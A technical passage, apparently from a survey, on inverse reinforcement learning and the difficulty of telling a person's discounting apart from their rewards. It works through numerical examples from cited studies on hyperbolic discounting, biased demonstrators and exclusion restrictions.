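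It also doesn't hold in Xu and colleagues' own experiments, where rewards belong to squares on a grid and not to actions. There, the same policies can be uniquely optimal at every γ above 0. To see this, take any policy that is uniquely optimal at one discount factor, and let V be the values it gives the squares. For any other γ, set

reward(square) = V(square) − γ × E[V(next square)],

where the expectation assumes that the expert follows the policy. The squares keep the values V, so the same moves remain best. A lower γ may still improve predictions in these experiments, but not by reducing the number of policies that could be optimal.

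A more likely explanation is how one of the two algorithms handles squares outside the demonstrations. It has no data on what the expert would do there, so it calculates values as if the process ended at those squares. If every square had a reward of 1, the omitted rewards would be worth 99 at γ = 0.99 but only 1 at γ = 0.5. A lower γ makes the calculation less sensitive to expert behaviour that the observer has not seen, much as it makes a planner less sensitive to errors in its model of the world.

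### Experiments on four grids

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of grid. The expert had nine actions, moved at random 10% of the time, and had a discount factor of 0.99.

| Task | Size | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 on each of four goal squares |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 on each of six goal squares |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 on squares with an object, depending on its colour |
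| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1 near objects of both colours, −1 near the second colour alone |

Xu and colleagues used two IRL algorithms. Linear programming IRL finds rewards under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Maximum entropy IRL finds rewards that make the predicted visits to different kinds of square match the expert's visits. The version they used has no discount factor, so they varied its horizon, up to the true value of 20 steps.

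To choose the discount factor γ, they set aside 20% of the demonstrations and drew candidate values at random between 0 and 0.99. For each candidate, they inferred a reward function from the other 80% and counted the squares in the set-aside demonstrations where the predicted action differed from the expert's. They kept the pair of reward function and γ with the fewest such mistakes. They repeated this in ten random environments for each task.

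The best assumed horizon was shorter than the true one for both algorithms, in all four tasks and with every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the number of mistakes generally fell and then rose as the assumed horizon lengthened, as in the planning experiments. Choosing the horizon by cross-validation worked almost as well as choosing it by checking predictions against the expert's actions on every square, and it consistently led to fewer mistakes than assuming the true γ of 0.99.

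The best γ was high with the fewest demonstrations, fell sharply as the observer saw more, and then rose gradually. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very little data the observer is badly wrong about the expert at any γ, and a long horizon at least lets it extend what it has learned to nearby squares. This explanation is plausible, but Theorem 4.1 doesn't predict the initial fall, because c shrinks as N grows, so the γ that minimises the bound can only rise.

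With plenty of data, linear programming IRL made few mistakes even at a very low γ. This fits the earlier point that a reward function can compensate for a short horizon when the observer has seen nearly all of the expert's behaviour. Maximum entropy IRL did worse at very short horizons because it had to build its rewards from a few features of each square and could not just copy the expert's moves.

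The gridworld experiments may have favoured short horizons because every goal is worth the same and the expert heads for the nearest, which is usually the right choice for an impatient agent too. A low γ is riskier when an expert passes up a small nearby reward for a large distant one. The objectworlds allow such choices, and shorter horizons helped there as well, so the gridworlds' design cannot be the whole explanation.

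The other feature affects only maximum entropy IRL. Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations for each horizon to avoid a bias from cutting long demonstrations into pieces, and they kept the total number of demonstrated states the same. With 100 states, a horizon of 20 gave the observer five demonstrations, while a horizon of 5 gave it twenty, each from a random starting point. Shorter horizons therefore came with more varied data, an advantage that an observer with a fixed set of recordings would not have.

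### Accurate predictions and inaccurate goals

These experiments measure how often the observer predicts the expert's action, not how close the inferred rewards are to the true ones. An observer can predict every action and still infer rewards far from the true ones. In the earlier choice between rewards of 2 and 10, an observer who assumed γ = 0.8 for an agent with γ = 0.99 matched the agent's choices exactly but valued the later reward at 81.

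Cross-validation would not reveal such an error, because the held-out squares belong to the same grid. Suppose the expert walks through a doorway on the way to a goal. With a low assumed γ, the observer may infer a reward for the doorway, and this will correctly predict the expert's moves on nearby held-out squares. If someone moved the goal to the near side of the doorway, the observer would still expect the expert to go through the doorway. Detecting the mistake would require testing the inferred rewards on a changed grid.

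Counting wrong actions also gives every mistake the same weight, whether it leads the expert along a slightly longer path or into a heavy penalty. Theorem 4.1 concerns lost value, which would distinguish the two, but the predicted policy's loss is measured in the original environment, so the theorem doesn't cover transfer either.

Xu and colleagues' expert always had a discount factor of 0.99, but cross-validation always selected a lower γ, and the selected value changed with the amount of data. The selected γ is therefore not an estimate of the expert's patience, although Xu and colleagues describe the horizon as part of how the expert makes decisions and propose learning it together with the rewards. An adviser who treated it as one would judge a patient person to be impatient, and would revise that judgment after watching the same person for longer.

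Cross-validation also does not resolve the ambiguity between discounting and reward. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) encounter the same ambiguity in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, where several experts share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Choosing among the many possible pairs of γ and reward function by predictive accuracy is sensible for a program that only has to anticipate the expert in a familiar setting, but not for an assistant that will act on the inferred rewards in a new one.

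## Inferring goals and discounting together from a model of the bias

An observer who does not know how someone discounts can infer the discounting along with the rewards. This requires a model of how rewards and discounting together produce behaviour, and the conclusions depend heavily on that model.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one for people who discount hyperbolically and may also have false beliefs. Their agents choose by the softmax formula with precision α. When an agent considers taking action a in state s after a delay of d steps, the action's value is

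EU(s, a, d) = reward(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d+1)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is what the agent expects to do there. When the agent actually acts, d is 0. A naive agent predicts a′ from values at delay d+1, as if its later self would keep its present weights. A sophisticated agent predicts a′ from values at delay 0, which are the ones its later self will really use.

In the gym example, with k = 1 and α = 1, exercising and enjoying the benefit is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 from the start but −1 after paying. A naive agent expects to exercise 88% of the time, so buying a membership is worth −1 + 0.88 × 2 = 0.76 and it buys 68% of the time. A sophisticated agent expects to exercise 27% of the time, so buying is worth −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46 and it buys 39% of the time. Both exercise on 27% of occasions after paying. (The earlier figures for buying were 73% and 27%, because those agents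 did not allow for noise in their later choices.)

The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the behaviour. Suppose the observer knows the rewards, considers both types equally likely, and sees someone buy a membership and go home. A naive person does this with probability 0.68 × 0.73 = 0.50 and a sophisticated one with probability 0.39 × 0.73 = 0.28, so the probability that this person is naive rises from 50% to 64%.

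Evans and colleagues leave much more unknown: the utilities, the agent's beliefs about the world, k, α, and whether the agent is naive, is sophisticated or does not discount. They give each unknown an independent uniform prior within fixed limits. For each combination of values on a grid, a program multiplies the prior probability of the combination by the probability of the observed actions given those values.

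Bayes' rule does not remove the ambiguity between discounting and reward. If two combinations of discounting and reward give every action the same probability, no amount of data changes their relative odds from those in the prior. The method can reach useful conclusions because it allows few kinds of explanation. Discounting must follow the hyperbolic formula, and the method infers utilities for only a handful of restaurants. Econometricians also restrict rewards to help separate them from discounting. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how such restrictions narrow down β and δ for sophisticated agents, but the approach does not readily extend to naive ones.

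### Donuts and a vegetarian cafe

In Evans and colleagues' main example, an agent walks across a grid to get lunch at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest path towards the cafe but turns off at a donut store just before reaching it. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and eats at the cafe.

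Suppose k = 1, the nearer donut store is 5 steps from the start, and the farther one is 6. The cafe is 8 steps away by the path that passes the farther store and 10 by the detour. Donuts are worth 10 and the cafe 19.

| Where the agent is | Donuts | Cafe by the short path | Cafe by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/6 = 1.67 (nearer store) | 19/9 = 2.11 | 19/11 = 1.73 |
| One step from the farther store | 10/2 = 5.00 | 19/4 = 4.75 | |

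A naive agent with these utilities takes the short path towards the cafe but gives in to the donuts on the way, as Alice does. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the detour, as Beth does. An exponential discounter who knew the grid and chose without noise would neither give in on the way to the cafe nor take the detour.

With k = 1, Alice's route makes sense only if the cafe's utility is between 1.5 and 2 times that of donuts. If it were lower, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut store, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the other one. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 1.83 and 2.

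If k is unknown, the detour also gives information about k. If k is below 0.6, anyone who valued the cafe enough to make the detour could resist the donuts without it. At k = 2, the cafe must be worth between 1.91 and 2.33 times as much as donuts. A higher value for the cafe also goes with steeper discounting in the results from Evans and colleagues' program.

False beliefs add more possible explanations for Beth's choice. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles, found it shut and settled for the cafe. The model then gives high probability to combinations in which she likes noodles and believed the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her route would not be evidence of how much she likes noodles.

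In a third example, the same agent eats donuts in two episodes and goes to the cafe in one, taking Beth's detour. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and attributes the detour to noise. Evans and colleagues' full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because someone who likes the cafe more but often gives in to temptation could behave this way. "Prefers" here means that the cafe gives more total utility before discounting.

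A probability of 0.59, or odds of about 1.4 to 1, is only weak evidence. The probability also depends on the prior, and it rises when the prior makes high levels of noise less likely, because the detour is then harder to explain as a mistake.

### Agreement with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested the model by asking people to interpret the same episodes.

In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of either Alice's or Beth's route on a scale from 1 to 3. They knew that the agent was well informed, and they had seen two earlier episodes that suggested the agent preferred the cafe. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Other options included that the agent wanted variety or liked long walks.

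In the second experiment, participants wrote their own explanations without such hints. There were 31 for a version of Alice's route and 40 for a version of Beth's. The model's three most plausible explanations for each route matched the participants'. Both ranked mistaken beliefs and simple preferences (such as liking one donut branch more than the other) above time inconsistency. In the model, this is because temptation explains the routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

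In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut meals and one at the cafe, and 54% concluded that the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points as a 95% confidence interval, but for 50 people that is one standard error. The 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is still some evidence that people don't simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often, because then nearly everyone would have said donuts.

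The 54% is also hard to compare with the model's 0.59, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59% confident that the agent preferred the cafe and had given the answer they thought more likely, all 50 would have chosen the cafe.

These experiments show that people readily explain behaviour by temptation and false belief, and that the model includes the explanations they tend to think of. The experiments cannot show that the inferred preferences are correct, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no real preferences to check. The participants may also have relied on a common opinion that people who eat donuts would really rather eat vegetables. Swapping the names of the restaurants would test this. Evans and colleagues also want a better standard than human judgement.

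### Why a biased person can reveal more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about what they want than a rational person's would, if the observer models the bias correctly.

The earlier choice between a reward of 2 after one step and a larger reward after ten steps shows why. Suppose the observer knows that the later reward is either 10 or 20. An agent with γ = 0.99 waits in both cases, so the observer learns nothing from its choice. An agent with γ = 0.8 takes the reward of 2 if the later reward is 10 but waits if it is 20, so the observer can tell which it is from a single choice.

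The myopic agent's choice is informative here only because its threshold lies between the two candidate rewards. If the later reward were either 2.1 or 10, the patient agent's choice would show which it was, but the myopic agent would take the 2 either way.

Chan and colleagues measure how informative behaviour is by how much seeing the person's policy reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward (the mutual information between the two). They prove that in some cases a rational policy reveals nothing about the reward and a biased one reveals it completely. Suppose one action has an unknown positive reward and the other has a reward of 0. A rational person always takes the first, however large its reward is. Someone who follows the softmax formula takes it more often the larger the reward is, so an observer who knew α and the exact frequency could work out the reward.

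Their main practical example is a simulated driver who wants to merge into the right lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up speed. The observer knows how far ahead the driver plans but not which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead (each step is a tenth of a second) merge similarly whichever weight they have. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead merge if the weight is low, but if it is high enough they go off the road to overtake the front car. The observer can therefore learn more about how much a driver cares about speed when the driver is short-sighted.

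Chan and colleagues score the observer by log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the true reward), so lower scores are better. With four equally likely candidate rewards, an observer who learns nothing scores ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of inferred to true weights | Return from the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
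| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.86 |

The observer therefore learned almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver, while watching the most myopic one was as useful as ruling out two of the four candidates. The last two columns come from a second method, which picks a single best set of weights. A similarity of 1 means the inferred weights are in the right proportions, and a return of 1 is the best possible. The search began from the true weights, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. Even the badly wrong weights inferred from the far-sighted driver gave 86% of the best return, so a large error in the weights does not always reduce the return much on the same road.

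Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bias in 20 small random worlds, with 64 candidate reward functions in each. At its most informative strength, every bias except one (a distorted response to gains and losses) led to better inferences than rational behaviour did. Many other strengths, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse.

One of the eight biases is called hyperbolic discounting, but it differs from the kind in the gym example because it discounts a reward by the size of the value ahead, not by the delay. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that such a rule cannot represent a given discount function. The result is therefore weak evidence about naive and sophisticated agents.

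### What an observer loses by assuming rationality

Chan and colleagues found that modelling a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether.

For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 and α = 1 chooses between a reward of 2 and a later reward of either 10 or 20. It takes the 2 63% of the time if the later reward is 10, and 37% of the time if it is 20. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 would expect the agent almost never to take the 2, but would consider it about 8,500 times more likely if the later reward is 10 than if it is 20. After seeing the agent take the 2 once, this observer is almost certain that the later reward is 10. If the later reward is really 20, a single choice will mislead the observer in this way more than a third of the time.

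| What the observer assumes | Log loss after one choice |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.8, α = 1 (correct) | 0.66 |
| γ = 0.85, α = 1 | 0.71 |
| γ = 0.99, α = 1 | 2.0 |
| γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Nothing, and ignores the choice | 0.69 |

An approximate model of the bias can still be useful. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Mistaking a planning cut-off for a low discount factor, or the reverse, also did less harm than ignoring myopia. In the table, assuming 0.85 is far better than assuming 0.99, but still slightly worse than ignoring the choice.

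The observer can also limit errors in the inferred goals by assuming a lower precision α, which treats each choice as weaker evidence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this idea to the human feedback used to train language models. It varies the assumed precision with the response as well as the question, so that feedback that avoids a common bias still counts.

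Lower precision makes the observer less confident but does not correct the bias. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the observer expects the agent to take the 2 on 33% of occasions if the later reward is 10 and on 17% if it is 20. When the later reward is 20, the agent actually takes the 2 on 37% of occasions, which is closer to 33% than to 17%. After enough choices, the observer will be wrongly sure that the later reward is 10.

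### Inferring the discount function from known rewards

To model someone's bias correctly, an observer can learn about it by watching the person do a task whose rewards the observer already knows.

Schultheis and colleagues do this for discounting in continuous time. Their discount function has two parameters, here called a and b:

d(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a.

With a = 1 and b = 1/k, this is the ordinary hyperbola. Its weights add up to infinity, so in tasks with no time limit the method requires a > 1.

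The data are the moments when the person switches from one action to another. Someone who always takes the best action must value the two actions equally when they switch. The method therefore fits a and b by making the two Q-values as close as possible at every observed switch.

One of their simulated tasks is a choice between spending income and investing it. The following is a simplified version with a constant interest rate i. Spending a unit of income gives a reward of 1 immediately. Investing it gives a reward of i per unit of time for as long as the process lasts. Schultheis and colleagues interpret d(t) as the chance that the process has not ended by time t. If it is still going at time t, it will last for another (b + t)/(a − 1) on average. The person should therefore start investing when

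i × (b + t)/(a − 1) = 1, and so t = (a − 1)/i − b.

With a = 3 and b = 1, the switch comes at t = 3 if the interest rate i is 0.5 and at t = 7 if it is 0.25. A single switch cannot determine both parameters, since a = 4 and b = 3 also give a switch at t = 3 when i = 0.5. Observing both switches gives two equations, and only a = 3 and b = 1 satisfy them.

This works only because the observer knows the rewards. Suppose the person values interest w times as much as the observer thinks. The switch then comes at (a − 1)/(wi) − b, so the observer can learn b and the ratio (a − 1)/w, but not a by itself. Someone with a = 5 and w = 2 would switch at the same times as someone with a = 3 and w = 1. Schultheis and colleagues hold the reward function fixed, along with the way the environment works and the form of the discount function, and assume that the person acts optimally.

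They tested the method on simulated data from two tasks, with some noise in the switching times. They calculated how far apart the two Q-values were at the observed switches for each parameter pair in a grid. The gap was small near the true pair, and its slope mostly pointed towards that pair, so a search should end close to it.

Like Sozou's agent, which learns from surviving, the people in this model keep to their plans. In the simplified example, they plan from the beginning to spend until t = 3 and then invest, and they do. A naive agent that restarted the same discount function at every moment would also plan to invest from t = 3, but at every moment it would find spending better. It would never switch to investing, so this method would have no data from which to infer its discounting.

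Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, likewise assume known rewards, but they infer what a driver tends to overlook. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different attention biases and observed 125 drives by each. They estimated the tendency to ignore traffic cones (penalty of 10) more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars (penalty of 100). In their model, drivers pay more attention to whatever matters more for their plans, so they usually notice parked cars even if they are biased against it, which can make the most harmful biases the hardest to measure.

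### Learning the bias from many tasks

All these methods require someone to specify the form of the bias, and choosing the wrong form can be harmful. Shah and colleagues return to the student who underestimates how long a paper will take and misses the deadline. An observer who explained this by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on that conclusion could delete the paper to let the student enjoy writing it again.

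Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to predict the policy the observed person would follow, given a map and a set of rewards. They then searched for the rewards that made the network reproduce the person's behaviour in a new task.

Even unlimited data on a person's behaviour cannot separate their rewards from their way of planning if that planning could take any form, so the researchers had to add assumptions. Both algorithms assume that the person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. The first also assumes that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks. Its network learned from 7,000 such tasks, and the researchers then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. Its network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent,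 then adjusts to the person's behaviour while the algorithm infers the rewards.

The test used 12 kinds of simulated person and grids with seven rewards or penalties. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that a machine obtained by planning with the inferred rewards. The planner was a neural network in the first four columns of results. In the last column, it was an exact calculation that assumed optimal behaviour.

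| Simulated person | Assumes optimal | Assumes softmax | Learns bias, some rewards known | Learns bias, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% | 96.7% |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
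| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 48.0% |

Learning the bias was better on average than either fixed assumption, but the gains were modest. For hyperbolic discounters without noise, the exact planner did best even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal, because the neural network's planning errors did more harm than the wrong assumption. Shah and colleagues suggest that a machine can do well on these grids if it finds the square with the highest reward, where the person often ends up. A test that depended on how much the person valued the smaller temptations would probably have been harder.

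With noise, knowing some rewards made a large difference. Without known rewards, learning the bias was about as good as assuming softmax choice. The second algorithm also needed the assumption of near-optimality. Without the initial training on an optimal agent, its average fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

### Learning rewards directly from labelled behaviour

An observer who has examples of behaviour with known rewards may not need to model the person's planning. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person, including noisy and noise-free hyperbolic discounters. In every case, it did at least as well as the earlier algorithm that used known rewards.

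It can also learn from behaviour that does not achieve the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards that place. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards, where 1 means that the object was at the goal throughout.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could produce the observed behaviour, weighted by their probability in the training data. Suppose that 80% of students who study on 73% of evenings have rewards of −8 for studying and 10 for the exam, while the other 20% have rewards of 1 and 0. For any student who behaves this way, the method infers rewards of −6.2 and 8.

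Acting on this average gives the best expected result across all such students. For example, if the school cancels the exam, a machine would advise against studying, which is right for 80% of them and wrong for the students who enjoy it. The ambiguity between discounting and reward remains, but the training examples determine how the machine resolves it.

The method therefore depends on examples that resemble the people it will be used on. If the training data came from a school where most students enjoy studying, the method would draw the wrong conclusion from the same behaviour elsewhere. The method also needs reward labels for all the situations the machine may get into. Where labels were missing, the inferred rewards were sometimes too high, and robots learned to exploit the errors. On a harder version of the robot task, cutting the data from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labels each to 80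 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.02.

In all these tests the labels came from simulators. To train on real people, researchers would first have to find out what those people want in thousands of cases. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason. If researchers collected rewards by asking or observing people, they would have to assume how biased the answers were, and a mistake in that assumption would go unnoticed. A game with money prizes avoids some of the difficulty, but how someone discounts small prizes may be a poor guide to how they discount their health.

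### People who are still learning what they like

The methods so far assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same while the observer watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. The paper's model leaves out discounting by setting γ to 1.

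What the observer can learn depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero, they can identify the best option by predicting that the person will repeat their latest choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better that option is, because a person who ends up always choosing thrillers doesn't show how much more they like them than the alternatives.

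If the person instead follows the softmax formula, they still occasionally choose worse options as their estimates approach the true rewards. An observer who knows the precision α and the sum of all the rewards can then work out each reward from how often the person chooses each option.

Learning could also explain the restaurant episodes. Someone who eats donuts twice and then goes to the cafe may have been trying both. The agents in Evans and colleagues' model can be wrong about which restaurants are open, but they know from the start how much they like the food. The model could therefore explain such a change of habit only by temptation, noise or a false belief about the restaurants.

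## Observations that can separate discounting from reward

An observer can often separate discounting from reward by comparing situations that have the same immediate rewards but different later consequences. Any difference in behaviour must then come from how the person weighs the future. Econometricians call the assumption of equal immediate rewards an exclusion restriction, because it excludes whatever differs between the situations from the reward function.

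Suppose a worker is offered jobs that each require the same unknown effort c and pay 10, some one step later and others two steps later. Declining a job is worth 0, and α = 1. The log-odds of accepting (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of accepting to that of declining) are then −c + 10γ for jobs that pay one step later and −c + 10γ² for jobs that pay two steps later.

The observer finds log-odds of 1 and −0.6. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown effort:

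10γ − 10γ² = 1.6, and so γ(1 − γ) = 0.16.

This equation has two solutions. The worker may have γ = 0.8 and an effort of 7, or γ = 0.2 and an effort of 1.

| Payment arrives after | Log-odds if γ = 0.8 and c = 7 | Log-odds if γ = 0.2 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1.00 (accepts 73%) | 1.00 (accepts 73%) |
| Two steps | −0.60 (accepts 35%) | −0.60 (accepts 35%) |
| Three steps | −1.88 (accepts 13%) | −0.92 (accepts 28%) |

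The second step of delay lowers the weight on the payment by 0.16 for both workers, from 0.8 to 0.64 for the patient worker and from 0.2 to 0.04 for the impatient one. A third step lowers it by another 0.128 for the patient worker but only 0.032 for the impatient one, so choices about jobs that pay after three steps separate the two explanations. About 60 such choices would usually be enough.

With three delays, the observer can work out the discount factor γ without knowing what the payment is worth to the worker. Under exponential discounting, each further step of delay lowers the log-odds by γ times as much as the step before. The patient worker's log-odds fall by 1.6 and then by 1.28, so γ is 1.28/1.6, or 0.8.

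### Why several discount factors may fit

Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, study exclusion restrictions in problems where people go on making choices. They make the usual assumption that one action in each state, the reference action, has a reward of 0. For any γ, and with α = 1, the value of every state is then

V(s) = −log π(reference action | s) + γ × E[V(next state)],

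where the expectation assumes that the person takes the reference action. The first term is large when the person seldom takes that action, which shows that the alternatives are much better. The exclusion restriction says that some action has the same reward in two particular states, so the observer keeps only those discount factors for which the two rewards calculated from these values agree.

Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition, only finitely many discount factors pass this test, leaving aside values arbitrarily close to 1. This narrows the possibilities greatly, since behaviour alone is consistent with every γ. Researchers had often assumed that one such comparison would identify the true value, but it may not. In one example with three states and two actions, both 0.34 and 0.95 pass.

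The number of discount factors that fit depends on how long an action's effects last. If the effects disappear once the person has taken the reference action ρ times, at most ρ discount factors fit. In the job example, the effects last two steps and two discount factors fit. When a fleet manager replaces a bus engine, its mileage resets to zero whatever it was before, so a suitable restriction leaves at most one discount factor in that problem.

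A known end date can also separate discounting from reward. On the last day of a course, a student has no later days to consider, so their choices reveal the immediate rewards. If those rewards were the same the day before, any difference in behaviour between the two days reveals the discount factor γ.

When one restriction leaves several candidate discount factors, a second may eliminate the wrong ones. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90, and another allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. This works with exact choice probabilities but is unreliable with real data. When they changed the probabilities by too little to affect the second decimal place, no discount factor satisfied both restrictions. By an illustrative standard of fit, the data were then compatible with any discount factor from 0.10 to 0.28 or from 0.79 to 0.91.

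Data can sometimes show that a restriction is false. In the job example, γ(1−γ) is never more than 0.25, so the two log-odds cannot differ by more than 2.5. A larger difference would mean that the jobs require different amounts of effort or that some other assumption is wrong. Smaller violations go unnoticed. If the worker has γ = 0.8 and the later-paying jobs take 0.5 more effort, the difference is 2.1, and the observer concludes that γ is 0.7 or 0.3, since both values fit the data perfectly.

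### Finding such comparisons in real life

One comparison cited by Abbring and Daljord uses an American insurance plan for prescription drugs. Patients paid 25% of the price until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full price until it reached $5,726. A myopic patient would cut back only after reaching the first threshold. A far-sighted patient who is close to it late in the year would cut back earlier, since each purchase brings the higher price nearer. The comparison relies on the restriction that a prescription has the same immediate value to a patient at two levels of spending below the threshold. That is doubtful if patients who have spent more are also sicker. They would then keep buying and look more short-sighted than they are.

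In another study, of a petrol station's reward scheme, customers bought petrol more often as they accumulated points, which suggests that they were looking ahead to the reward. But frequent drivers collect more points, so a comparison of different customers could show the same pattern even if nobody looked ahead.

The delay between buying food and eating it also varies. If people eat their newest purchases last, they wait longer to eat a new one when they already have more food at home. Akca and Otter (2014), in *Identifying the Discount Factor of Forward Looking Consumers*, find that this rule can identify the discount factor without assumptions about what consumers expect.

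Most other methods need assumptions about what people expect, and econometricians usually assume that those expectations are correct. A worker who doubts that a payment will arrive looks impatient, so comparing delays measures patience and trust together.

The estimate may also reflect how much thought people give to a decision. Daljord and two colleagues compared purchases of a margarine brand when its rivals' prices differed. A rival's price should not affect how much someone enjoys the brand, but it helps predict future prices, which matter if buying a brand today forms a habit. They estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. That would make any reward a year away practically worthless, so the estimate more plausibly reflects that shoppers hardly plan their margarine purchases.

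Comparing choices in situations with the same future but different immediate rewards reveals the difference in rewards, whatever the discount factor γ is. Suppose firms already in a market stay with log-odds of 2, and newcomers in the same conditions enter with log-odds of −1. If both would face the same future once in the market, and the same future once out of it, the difference of 3 is the cost of entry. *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters* (2018) shows that an observer can recover switching costs of this kind in games between firms without knowing γ.

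### Changing the environment or comparing people

Suppose two students have the same rewards but different discount factors, which the observer knows to be 0.9 and 0.5. The first studies with log-odds of 1 and the second with log-odds of −3. If r is the reward for studying and b is the benefit from the exam, then

r + 0.9b = 1 and r + 0.5b = −3,

so b = 10 and r = −8.

Cao and colleagues consider an observer who sees the choices of two people with the same reward function, or of one person in two environments, and who knows α and the discount factor in each case. They prove that at most one reward function explains both sets of choices, apart from a constant added to every reward, if the two cases are "value-distinguishing". This means that no potential shaping fits both cases unless the potential is constant.

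This condition is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace it with an equivalent one that a computer can test by calculating the rank of a matrix built from the discount factors and transition probabilities. If only the discount factors differ, the actions must also differ enough in where they lead.

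Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of people is enough to identify the reward if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. Someone may enjoy sunny days more than rainy ones whatever they do, and their choices would never show it. An adviser doesn't need to know about this preference as long as nobody can change the weather.

Even when the condition holds, small errors in the data can greatly change the inferred benefit. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the students' log-odds changes the inferred benefit by 0.25. With factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the same error changes it by 10. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

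The larger difficulty is that an observer seldom knows anyone's discount factor. If the students' discount factors were 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, the rewards would be −4 and 10. Changing one student's circumstances can help here, but it has to be the right change:

- If the exam has only a 50% chance of taking place, the log-odds fall from 1 to −3.5. This gives r = −8 and γb = 9, so the observer learns that the student dislikes studying but still cannot separate γ from the benefit.
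- If the exam takes place one step later than usual, the log-odds are 0.1. Since r = −8, γ²b must be 8.1, and γ is 8.1/9 = 0.9.

An observer who can choose the environments may need only a few. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a method for inferring rewards to a chosen accuracy, in which the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A designer testing a machine in simulation can choose environments this freely, but few observers of human life can.

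Yao and colleagues also treat the experts' discount factors as unknown. They assume the experts share a reward function that depends only on the state. For each combination of discount factors, the observer checks whether a single such function can explain all the experts' behaviour. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong combinations become harder to fit.

Yao and colleagues tested whether rewards and discount factors can be identified from the behaviour of experts with different horizons, using three small simulated tasks and discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted. With two experts in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors fitted, each with its own reward function, and about 40% of those reward functions predicted behaviour badly in new tasks. Rawat and Rust cite the work as showing that experts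 with different horizons identify both rewards and discount factors, which is too strong because Yao and colleagues observed this in three tasks and did not prove it in general.

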